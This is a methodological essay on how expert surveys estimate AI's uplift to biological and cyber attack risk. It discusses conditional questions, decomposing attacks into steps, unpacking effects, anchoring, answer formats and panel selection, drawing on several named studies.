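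LEAP's scenarios are broader still. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. As the institute writes, the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. Experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 would be $25 billion if progress through 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. They answered in May and June 2026, when almost half the year was over, and AI progress after 2026 can't affect that year's losses. Some of the $6 billion gap may come from faster progress in the second half of 2026, but respondents probably also took the rapid scenario as a sign that AI was already further along.

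The better reading depends on how the answer will be used. A government that wants to know how worried to be when a model passes a test needs the first reading, which includes everything the result implies about other AI capabilities. A company deciding whether to remove a capability from its model needs the second, because removing it does not change general AI progress. In the example above, removal would halve the risk, but a company that relied on the first reading would expect to cut it by four-fifths. A question can specify the first reading by adding "and you learn nothing else", or the second by adding "and all other AI capabilities develop as you now expect".

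### Asking for both estimates side by side

In most of these surveys, the same person gives the baseline and the conditional estimate, often minutes apart. Respondents can reasonably assume that researchers who ask about a capability think it matters. Someone who thinks it makes no difference has to write the same number twice, which may feel like failing to answer. The more scenarios a survey includes, the more it may look like a ranking exercise.

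SaferAI's ransomware study gives a hint of this. Its experts saw all the benchmark tasks together, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this biased them towards estimates that rise steadily with difficulty. However, one expert gave the same estimate for every task on one risk factor, so seeing the tasks together evidently did not always have this effect. Another gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, which they had apparently ignored.

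The survey that accompanied Active Site's laboratory trial included something close to a control for the effect of conditional wording. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If only 5% of novices succeeded, much as in the real trial, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. At 25% it was 0.7%, and at 50% it was 1.3%. So respondents didn't raise their estimates just because the question was conditional. But they could easily recognise the 5% result as the one in which nothing new had happened. The nearly linear rise across the three answers could also come from either careful thought or a feeling that more success should mean more risk.

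The timing of the survey also matters. Before the real results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to succeed, so a 25% success rate a year later would have given that forecaster no reason to worry more. After the real figure turned out to be 5%, a 25% rate would have been startling. The published summary does not specify which of the two surveys produced the rise to 0.7%, so it is hard to judge how surprising the condition was to respondents.

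One alternative is to give half the panel the baseline question and the other half the conditional one. Respondents then can't compare the two questions, but the panel has to be large. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. With that much spread, chance differences between two groups of 35 people could easily hide a doubling of the estimates. A strong reason to keep asking each person for both estimates is that it cancels out general optimism or pessimism. An easier check is to add a capability that should make no difference to the outcome and see how many respondents raise their estimates anyway.

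### How the answer depends on the condition

The conditional results look like measurements of one thing, the danger of AI, but the conditions and the comparisons behind them vary:

| Survey | Condition | Compared with | Median estimate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches a top team on a virology troubleshooting test | Baseline estimate | 0.3% to 1.5% | 5 | 1.2 points |
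| Williams and colleagues | AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | Baseline estimate | 0.3% to 1.25% | 4.2 | 0.95 points |
| Parry and colleagues | In a future trial, 25% of novices with language models succeed and 5% of those without | Baseline estimate | 0.3% to 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.4 points |
| Parry and colleagues | In a future trial, 50% of novices succeed | A trial in which 5% succeed | 0.3% to 1.3% | 4.3 | 1 point |
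| Righetti, whole panel | AI coaches lone attackers in laboratory work and planning | No further AI progress | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6 | 0.5 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Slow AI progress | $46 billion to $70 billion of reported cybercrime losses in 2031 | 1.5 | $24 billion |

The first two rows are in a surprising order. A good score on a troubleshooting test produced a higher estimate (1.5%) than half of non-experts being able to make influenza (1.25%), even though the second is much closer to an attack. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the experts evidently treated the score as at least as alarming as the skill it is supposed to predict. That makes sense if they took the score as a sign of much wider progress.

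In the third row, a fivefold increase in novices' success at laboratory tasks goes with little more than a doubling of the risk, so here too risk rises less than skill. Most respondents thought success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with being able to make influenza virus. They saw a weaker link between the trial and outbreaks, so most of their doubt was about what happens after the laboratory work.

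The cybercrime figures have the smallest ratio, partly because they compare rapid AI progress with slow progress. Reported losses were almost $21 billion in 2025, so experts expected them to more than double by 2031, to $46 billion, even with slow progress. That $46 billion already includes any losses AI causes under slow progress, and the $24 billion is only the extra loss from rapid progress. Total losses from ordinary crime also have less room to multiply than the chance of a rare disaster.

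A single condition can have different effects on different outcomes. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to suppose that widely available AI could help a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit. Under that condition, the median chance of at least one worm attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more of damage roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

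### When the condition comes true

Williams and colleagues asked experts about 2028 on the assumption that AI had reached each capability by the first quarter of 2026. Most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected the virology result after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the panel answered, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists on the test. AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

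A perfectly consistent expert who had learned only that o3 passed the test would now give an estimate of 1.5%. But people who saw o3 pass also saw what the rest of the world looked like at the time. The respondent in the earlier example would give 1.24% after learning only about the capability, but 0.4% after also seeing that general progress was still slow. A result that comes five years early can even make a test seem less important, if models turn out to be able to pass it without being much help in a laboratory.

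The missed date is also a reason to doubt the conditional estimate. Experts who thought this capability was at least five years away had an inaccurate picture of AI at the time, and they used that picture to estimate the capability's consequences. They may have overestimated them because they imagined the more advanced AI of the 2030s, or they may equally have underestimated them because they had little reason to think about something so distant.

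Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after August 2025, when the virology result was already public, and their panel's median for a somewhat broader event was 0.3%. If experts had moved to their earlier conditional estimate, the median should have been nearer 1.5%. The panels were different, and some respondents may not have heard about the result or may have expected better safeguards, but nothing here suggests a fivefold jump. The 1.5% records how much weight experts gave the test in advance and is a good reason to ask the same people again, but it shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of the current risk.

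It can be unclear whether a condition has been met. The institute's summary describes the virology milestone in one place as matching the top team and in another as outperforming it. Broader conditions, such as "AI lifts novices to expert level", are even harder to judge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they had language models. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first result would satisfy the condition, but the second would not.

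Cyber conditions go out of date quickly too. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. By October 2025, when Murray and colleagues ran their final simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%, and the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. Their "state of the art" estimates apply to attackers with AI at that level and don't account for the advances of 2026.

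SaferAI's design handles this better than a single milestone would. Its experts gave estimates for five levels of difficulty, so a user can look up the latest benchmark scores and use the estimate for the matching level. The top level is an AI that solves every benchmark task. Models that reach it all get the same score, and the panel gave no estimate for anything more capable.

### One judgement or many steps

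All the conditional questions above about epidemics ask for an overall judgement. The alternative is to divide an attack into parts, ask about each and calculate the total. Murray and colleagues calculate expected yearly damage as:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. One reason to divide risk this way is that AI can affect it in several ways. It might, for instance, bring in new attackers or make existing ones more successful, and a defender would respond differently to each.

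Small effects compound quickly in such a calculation. If AI makes each of five steps 1.2 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times as likely to succeed. At 1.5 times per step, it becomes 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as likely. Two experts who seem close on every step can therefore differ by a factor of three on the total. Similarly, an expert who answers slightly too high on every question ends up with a total that is much too high.

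A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits the compounding. Suppose four steps each have a 90% chance of success without AI and the fifth has 10%. Even if AI made the four easy steps certain and the hard one 1.5 times as likely, the attack would become only about 2.3 times as likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues saved time by not asking about factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more. Each of these could rise by a factor of at most 1.18, so leaving out one matters little, but leaving out three could miss a combined factor of up to 1.6.

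Multiplying the steps' probabilities is only correct if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Righetti warned reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which long chains tend to produce totals that are too low. People forget that anyone who gets past the first step is unusual. If only 1% of science graduates could make a virus, that 1% would be skilled and determined, so they would probably be better than average at avoiding the police. People may also hesitate to give very high probabilities. If the true chance is 80% at each of five steps, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, but a cautious respondent who answers 60% for each step implies only 8%.

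The warning didn't solve the problem. One reviewer couldn't work out how to make operational success conditional on laboratory success, because "they are too intertwined". Another feared that the process would compound errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". SaferAI tells experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. This is enough if the steps form a strict chain, since nobody reaches step four without completing steps one to three. But the experts still have to remember what kind of attacker gets that far.

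AI's effects on different parts of the model can also reinforce each other. In Righetti's model, raising the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share of them who try to make a virus, to one in a million, leaves deaths below 33,000. Doing both takes the total above 100,000. If easier attacks attract more attackers, a respondent who considers each part with the others held fixed will miss much of the increase. Defenders counter some of this increase by spending more when losses grow, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out new defences. An expert who gives a single overall estimate can take all this into account, though nobody can check whether they did.

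Dividing the question does show where people disagree. In the ransomware study, the nine experts' estimates of uplift varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. For quantities, the variation also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This might mean that experts understand the technical steps of an attack better than the criminal economy around it. Murray and colleagues caution that the difference could simply be due to the scale. If a step has a 40% baseline, its uplift can't exceed 2.5-fold, but an expert can estimate that AI will multiply the number of attackers by a hundred. Comparing odds instead of probabilities would help to separate the two explanations, because odds have no upper limit. For example, an increase from 40% to 90% multiplies the odds by 13.5.

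Righetti checked the calculation against respondents' overall judgement by letting them depart from it in a final "all things considered" estimate. Several did, but on the whole the model approximated their beliefs well. This is only weak support for the model's structure, because respondents had just seen the calculated figure and had earlier read Righetti's own reasoning. A stronger test would ask for the overall figure first. Righetti's instructions begin with a ten-minute "flash" estimate of the number of capable people and the likelihood of an attack. Comparing each person's flash estimate with the later calculation would show how far working through the parts had changed their view, although some of the change would come from reading the evidence.

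Present evidence does not justify replacing either method with the other. Step-by-step estimates are better for deciding where to put defences, but calculating the total risk from them can hide disagreement. If experts agree about every step and still disagree about the overall risk, they are rejecting the organisers' model, and only a direct question about the total will reveal this.

### Listing the ways an attack could happen

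Researchers can also divide an event into alternatives, such as an epidemic started by a state, by an organised group or by a lone attacker. To get the chance of the whole event, they add the chances of the alternatives, rather than multiplying as they would for steps. Psychologists call this kind of division unpacking and have studied it for decades. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) distinguishes two forms. In implicit unpacking, respondents still give one estimate, but the question mentions some of the possibilities. In explicit unpacking, they estimate the possibilities separately and the researchers add up the answers.

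Unpacking an event into a list of possibilities usually raises the total probability people assign to it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler incorporated this finding into support theory in 1994. The theory holds that a person's probability for an event depends on how explicitly the question describes it. A list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013) adds that the excess grows as the division gets finer. Professional experience with probabilities doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *The importance of probability interference in social science* (2007) mentions studies that found it in option traders.

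Reminders may not be the whole explanation. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) derives the effect from random error alone. In its model, people judge a probability by counting remembered cases, and they misclassify each case with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP

For a rare event this is roughly P + d, so the error pushes the estimate up. If the event is divided into n parts, the error adds about d to each part's estimate, and the total exceeds the estimate for the undivided event by (n − 1) × d. The model also predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite will add to 100% on average, which experiments confirm. Nobody can remember cases of an AI-assisted epidemic, so the model doesn't apply directly to surveys of uplift, but any error that can't push an estimate below zero tends to push small estimates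 up.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment in which people judged the chance of death from disease. They gave a lower estimate when the question named an unlikely cause, pneumonia, followed by diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. An unlikely example seems to make the whole category feel less likely, which support theory doesn't predict. Experts could therefore give a lower estimate if a question about AI-enabled attacks opens with a far-fetched one, and a higher estimate if it lists plausible ones.

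Several estimates in this field are sums of this kind. Righetti adds up the risk from three types of people, and the XPT figure for biological weapons is the sum of separate predictions for states and non-state groups. If each part is slightly too high, the total will be too high, but the effect on uplift depends on whether researchers express it as a difference or a ratio. Suppose they divide a question into three parts and each estimate is 0.1 percentage points too high, both with and without AI. True risks of 0.3% without AI and 1.5% with it then become 0.6% and 1.8%. The difference is still 1.2 percentage points, but the ratio drops from five to three.

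## Anchors: supplied numbers, question order and answer format

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100, asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

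A simple measure of the effect is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors, which here is 20/55, or 36%. A score of 0% means that the anchor had no influence, and 100% means that people in effect repeated it.

Respondents can also produce their own anchors. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and didn't adjust far enough from the result, so the order of the numbers changed the median estimate more than fourfold.

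Anchors influence professionals only slightly less. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents inspect a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. The agents' valuations moved by about 41% of the gap between the prices, compared with 48% for business students. The agents nevertheless denied that the asking price had influenced them. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The average sentence was 5.3 months among those who rolled a 3 and 7.8 months among those who rolled a 9.

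An asking price is a better guide to a house's value than a dice roll, because the seller presumably knows something about the house. An estate agent with little other information should give it some weight. A number is informative if respondents would still use it after learning its source, and otherwise it only biases their answers. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from a single set of answers, because the answers move towards the number in both cases. Most numbers in surveys of AI uplift are informative to some degree, so the practical question is whether respondents give them too much weight.

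### The 25% baseline in the malware pilot

In their malware pilot, Murray and colleagues gave experts a figure of 25% for the chance of success without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study. The experts clearly used it as a starting point. Some of their first answers were 25.1% and 25.5%, which hardly anyone would give without adding a little to 25%. One expert justified a low estimate by saying that "an actor that has a 25% of success" would probably already have the relevant skills.

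The question gave a baseline of 25% and asked about success with AI, so an expert who saw no reason to move away from 25% was right to stay there. Anchoring is a mistake when an expert has reason to adjust the estimate but adjusts it too little.

Five experts completed all the tasks without misreading the question. These are their final estimates for the first four tasks, with the time that the fastest human team needed for each:

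| Expert | Group | 7 minutes | 42 minutes | 123 minutes | 244 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28% | 45% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 28% | 35% | 32% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 28% | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 25.5% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 25.5% | 28% | 30% | 33% |

Both experts in group B stayed within eight percentage points of the 25% baseline, even for an AI that could solve a problem that took the fastest humans four hours. They may have adjusted too little from the baseline. But their group also argued that puzzles are isolated challenges, while real malware development involves many interconnected problems, which would also explain the small adjustments. Group A saw the same baseline and gave estimates as high as 60%, so the baseline did not keep every estimate close to it.

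The experts worked through the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The table suggests that they could resist this inclination, since two of the five lowered their estimates between the 42-minute task and the 123-minute task, and one left theirs unchanged. Expert 1 explained that the longer task was more tedious but needed less creativity.

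These decreases are harder to justify than the increases. The question named the hardest task the AI could solve, so an AI that reached the 123-minute task could presumably solve the 42-minute one too, and should be at least as useful to an attacker. Estimates should therefore not fall as the named task gets harder, and any bias would be in how much they rise.

Reversing the order for half of the experts would have helped measure this bias. Suppose experts exaggerate each step between tasks by two percentage points because they feel the answer should change. An expert who starts with the easiest of the five tasks then ends up eight points too high on the hardest, while one who starts with the hardest ends up eight points too low on the easiest. The first expert's estimate is therefore eight points above the second's on every task, which would reveal the effect. Averaging the two orders would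 not remove the bias, since both experts exaggerate the steps, and only each expert's first estimate is free of it.

This test would not have worked with five experts. Each group discussed one task at a time, so the researchers could only have varied the order between groups, and group A's estimates for the 244-minute task were already about 25 points above group B's. The experts also knew the solving times, so they would have known which tasks were supposed to be harder, whatever the order.

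Withholding the 25% baseline would have revealed what each expert believed about attackers without AI, but in a panel this small, differences in those beliefs could easily have hidden what the experts thought about AI. Suppose two experts agree that a certain AI doubles the odds of success, but one thinks unaided groups succeed 10% of the time and the other thinks 40%. Without a supplied baseline, they would answer 18% and 57% and seem to disagree about AI. With a baseline of 25%, both would answer 40%.

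Any error in a supplied baseline carries over to the results. If unaided groups really succeed only 10% of the time, the 40% in this example should be 18%. A good compromise would have been to ask the experts for their own baseline first and then tell them to assume 25%. This would have taken one extra question and shown how many of them doubted that figure.

### Righetti's reviewers and the author's estimates

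The eleven people who reviewed Righetti's model read the evidence and reasoning for each part of it, rather than just a single number, and their estimates were close to Righetti's. Righetti put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to about 1.0% with AI coaching, and the reviewers' medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti and the median reviewer both expected 2,000 deaths a year without further AI progress.

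This might be because the draft persuaded them, since people who have read the same case studies and statistics should agree more than people who haven't. The reviewers also disagreed with Righetti on some points. The median expert thought that AI coaching would raise the number of people able to make a known virus to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000. Experts and superforecasters also thought that the chance of an attack growing into an epidemic depended on the type of attacker, whereas Righetti had used the same chance for all types.

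The less flattering explanation is that eleven people with little data of their own saw a figure and stayed near it. Righetti had deliberately chosen experts with different published views, which makes the closeness of the medians more suspicious. It is tempting to reply that some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap at all, so the draft can't have had much hold on them. But this reply doesn't work, because a strong anchor can leave a lot of disagreement in place. Suppose the anchor pulls every reviewer a fraction w of the way towards it, measured in ratios because the probabilities are small:

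answer = (own view)^(1 − w) × (anchor)^w

Suppose w is 0.4, about the strength found in the estate agents. With an anchor of 0.15%, a reviewer who privately believes 10% would answer 1.9%, and one who believes 0.001% would answer 0.007%. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 250, which is still large enough that their ranges would not overlap.

The same formula can be run backwards to estimate what the medians would have been without the draft:

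| Strength of the pull (w) | Median without further AI progress | Median with AI coaching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3.2 |

So a moderate pull from the draft would hardly have changed the result, and only a very strong one would have hidden a large disagreement with Righetti. The calculation assumes that the draft pulled everyone equally, and nobody knows whether the strength of anchoring measured for house prices applies to epidemics. It still suggests that Righetti's baseline estimates hold up under ordinary anchoring better than critics might expect. However, the reviewers read an earlier draft, while the report compares their answers with Righetti's final estimates, so part of the agreement could come from Righetti moving towards the reviewers.

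Righetti describes the design as a trade-off between giving people detailed information and anchoring them to it. Righetti presents the larger survey by Williams and colleagues as a complement, because its respondents saw none of the authors' estimates or reasoning. Those respondents gave a higher figure, 0.3% a year, but it covers all human-caused epidemics, so it doesn't show that the draft lowered the estimates of Righetti's reviewers.

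The five superforecasters whom Righetti recruited from that survey had already answered similar questions, and they may not be typical of its panel. Righetti had also used data from the larger survey to build the model, so the anchor included some of the "unanchored" opinion.

In their later study of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti left their own estimates out of the briefing they gave respondents. This seems the better default because respondents still get the evidence but have to produce the numbers themselves. The choice of evidence can also influence their answers.

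### Percentages against odds

The most dramatic result on answer format comes from a survey of the public, 912 college graduates, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave humanity a 5% chance of going extinct by 2100. The tournament's experts gave 6% and its superforecasters 1%.

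In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), the lifetime risk of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

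The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples. Percentages may pull people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" may remind them of lotteries. But the examples were also anchors, and several had extremely small probabilities. The median respondent rated extinction as slightly less likely than a newborn becoming president, which looks more like ranking the risk against the list than estimating it from scratch. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need four versions of the question: percentages and odds, each with and without examples. A further version could include only fairly common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

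The smaller number isn't obviously the better estimate. Someone who considers extinction possible but very unlikely may write 1% in one format and one in a million in the other, without a precise enough belief to choose between them.

The format had much less effect on the ratio between the two risks. AI accounted for 40% of the median extinction risk when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. If this holds more generally, surveys can measure uplift much more reliably as a ratio than as a difference. A fivefold increase could stay roughly fivefold under a change of format that shrinks a 1.2-point increase to almost nothing. One pair of questions put to the public is weak evidence for this, but the pattern would be easy to check.

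It is uncertain how much of this applies to experts. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but the first is weaker for surveys of AI uplift, since few virologists will have a settled opinion on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028.

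Even if experts were only a sixth as susceptible as the public, measured in orders of magnitude, changing the format would move their answers by a factor of nearly ten, which is more than the fivefold uplift reported by Williams and colleagues. But a quarter of the specialists and superforecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005% or less, so many of them don't treat 1% as the smallest available answer.

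### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Surveys about the future of AI provide better evidence of a framing effect on experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents estimated the probability of this happening by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

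Both versions ask about the same beliefs, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should give that answer in either one. But respondents who saw fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who saw fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a similar survey from 2016, also found differences between the two versions in every prediction question and in its pilot studies.

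The displayed dates may be the cause. A list that runs to 50 years makes a distant date seem normal, while someone who has to supply the years may start from the present and not move far enough. The researchers can't yet tell which version is more accurate, as they acknowledge in their 2024 preprint, and they combine the answers from both. The combined forecast was 24 years, which would be right only if the two versions erred in opposite directions by amounts that cancel out.

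Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) apparently did not find the effect in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, again using both versions of the question. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the versions' median forecasts (p = .882).

Their unfitted answers are less reassuring. The median AI researcher gave a 70% chance that AI would have experiences by 2100 when asked about fixed dates, but chose 2100 as the year for a 90% chance when asked about fixed probabilities. For the public, the medians were 60% by 2100 and 90% by 2075. The other surveys found gaps in the same direction. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because respondents who saw fixed probabilities could not answer "never". Someone who thought AI would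 probably never have experiences could give a low probability for 2100 in one version but had to invent a year in the other. Near-term answers were much more consistent across the two formats, so the effect may depend on the question and on how far ahead the forecast is.

Surveys of uplift need an arrival date for an AI capability to turn a conditional estimate into an overall risk. As a rough illustration, assume that a capability has the same chance of arriving every year. If it has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, it has an 11.5% chance of arriving within three. If the 50% point is 34 years away, the chance within three years is 5.9%. A change in framing that moved the 50% point from 17 to 34 years would therefore roughly halve the weight given to the conditional risk.

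Grace and colleagues also found a gap that may come partly from question order. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do all tasks and others when machines would be able to do all occupations. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation seems to consist of little more than tasks. Before answering, the occupations group had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that resists automation could well have pushed their answer later. But only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents may have understood "occupations" differently, so the 69-year gap doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

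Descriptions can also set a scale without containing the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* raises the concern that LEAP's ambitious "slow" scenario could make fast progress seem normal. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that other questions in the survey cover a wider range and that the institute was testing framing effects. The critique's most convincing point is that nobody can judge the size of such an effect from one version of a question, however reasonable the answers look.

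### Ways to limit anchoring

Asking for a first answer before showing any number is the easiest remedy. It preserves the respondent's original view and lets researchers measure how much the later material changed it. It doesn't guarantee a better final answer, because people can anchor on their own first attempt, as the students with the multiplication problem did. Some evidence supports also asking respondents to argue against the number. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low figure. Listing reasons why the figure might be wrong weakened its influence but did not remove it.

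There is good evidence that randomising the order of questions helps detect an order effect, but much less that it corrects one. Grace and colleagues could detect a twofold difference between two versions because 1,714 people had answered the question about tasks. In a panel of 70 whose answers spread as widely as those collected by Parry and colleagues, the effect would probably have to be around tenfold to be detectable. For a panel of that size, comparing answers given as percentages with answers given as odds is therefore a more promising test than varying the order of the scenarios. Randomising the order is still worthwhile in smaller panels, since it at least prevents every respondent from having the same bias on the same question.

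The institute's test with ten examples suggests that several reference points are not necessarily safer than one, because a list has its own range. An answer near the bottom of a list that ends at 1 in 10 million is very different from one near the bottom of a list that ends at 1 in 100. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing examples above and below the range of plausible answers and giving different lists to different respondents.

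Logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, are useful mainly because they spread out small probabilities. On a ten-centimetre linear scale from 0 to 100%, 0.3% and 1.5% are 0.3 and 1.5 millimetres from the zero end, so a respondent can barely mark the difference. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities (2013)* reports that medical experts estimating probabilities for patients with oesophageal cancer felt uncomfortable with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1. When they put several estimates on the same line, they seemed to space the marks for appearance. Experts who enter estimates for five attack scenarios side by side could do the same.

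A logarithmic scale needs a lower limit, however, and that limit determines the midpoint. If the scale runs from 0.01% to 100%, the midpoint is 1%. If it starts at 1 in 10 million, the midpoint is about 0.03%. If respondents treat the middle as a normal answer, their estimates could differ by a factor of about 30 because of the scale. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in *Response Scales* (1985) that people use scales this way. When the answer options for daily television viewing were mostly short times, 16% of German respondents reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when the options were mostly long times.

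An empty box that accepts either a percentage or odds avoids the midpoint, but it makes typing errors more likely, and a misplaced zero changes the answer tenfold. Showing each answer back in both forms, such as "0.3%, or about 1 in 333", would catch some of these errors and might also make the respondent reconsider. Researchers can compare formats by having the same people use both. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people answer two sets of forecasting questions in the first survey of a series and again in the fifth, with the format reversed. A two-wave uplift survey could borrow this design by asking half of the panel for percentages first and odds later, and the other half for the reverse.

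## Choosing and recruiting the panel

The choice of respondents can change a survey's result as much as the wording of its questions. Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out, Parry and colleagues asked their panel what share of novices with language models would complete the core tasks. The median superforecaster answered 16% and the median virologist 40%. A panel of only virologists would therefore have reported a median two and a half times as high as a panel of only superforecasters.

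### The knowledge an uplift question needs

Estimating how much AI would help a biological attacker requires four kinds of knowledge: how hard the laboratory work is for a beginner; who might want to attack and how long they would keep trying; what AI systems can do and how people use them in practice; and how to turn all this into a probability. For cyberattacks, experience of breaking into networks replaces laboratory experience.

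Laboratory experience matters because written instructions leave a lot out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that the main barrier for untrained people in biology is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge. Someone who has only read about a procedure may not realise how often beginners fail at it.

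People with experience can misjudge this too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial run by Active Site. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, the team assumed that 18.8% of novices with only the internet would complete the core tasks, and 40.4% of those who also had language models. In both groups, far fewer did. The team also expected novices to struggle with growing human cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it.

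Knowing about AI includes knowing what ordinary users do with it. In the trial, 40% of the novices with language models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A respondent who knew only the models' benchmark scores would have had little reason to expect these results.

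Few people have all of this knowledge, because each part usually takes years to learn in a different profession. Some of those who know most may also be unable or unwilling to answer freely. Intelligence officers have to keep secrets about attackers. Employees of AI companies may have used unreleased models, but they have a commercial interest in the result.

One solution is to ask each specialist only about their own field. A terrorism scholar could estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and a virologist how many of them would succeed in the laboratory. SaferAI did something similar for the baseline values in its cyber models by having a specialist in the relevant area review each model. But the specialists may have different attackers in mind. If the terrorism scholar is counting teenagers and the virologist is thinking of graduate students, multiplying their answers gives a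 figure that neither would accept.

### The panel in the 2025 biorisk study

Williams and colleagues recruited their 46 experts from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, and major workshops on AI and biosecurity. The panel's 22 superforecasters had all done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

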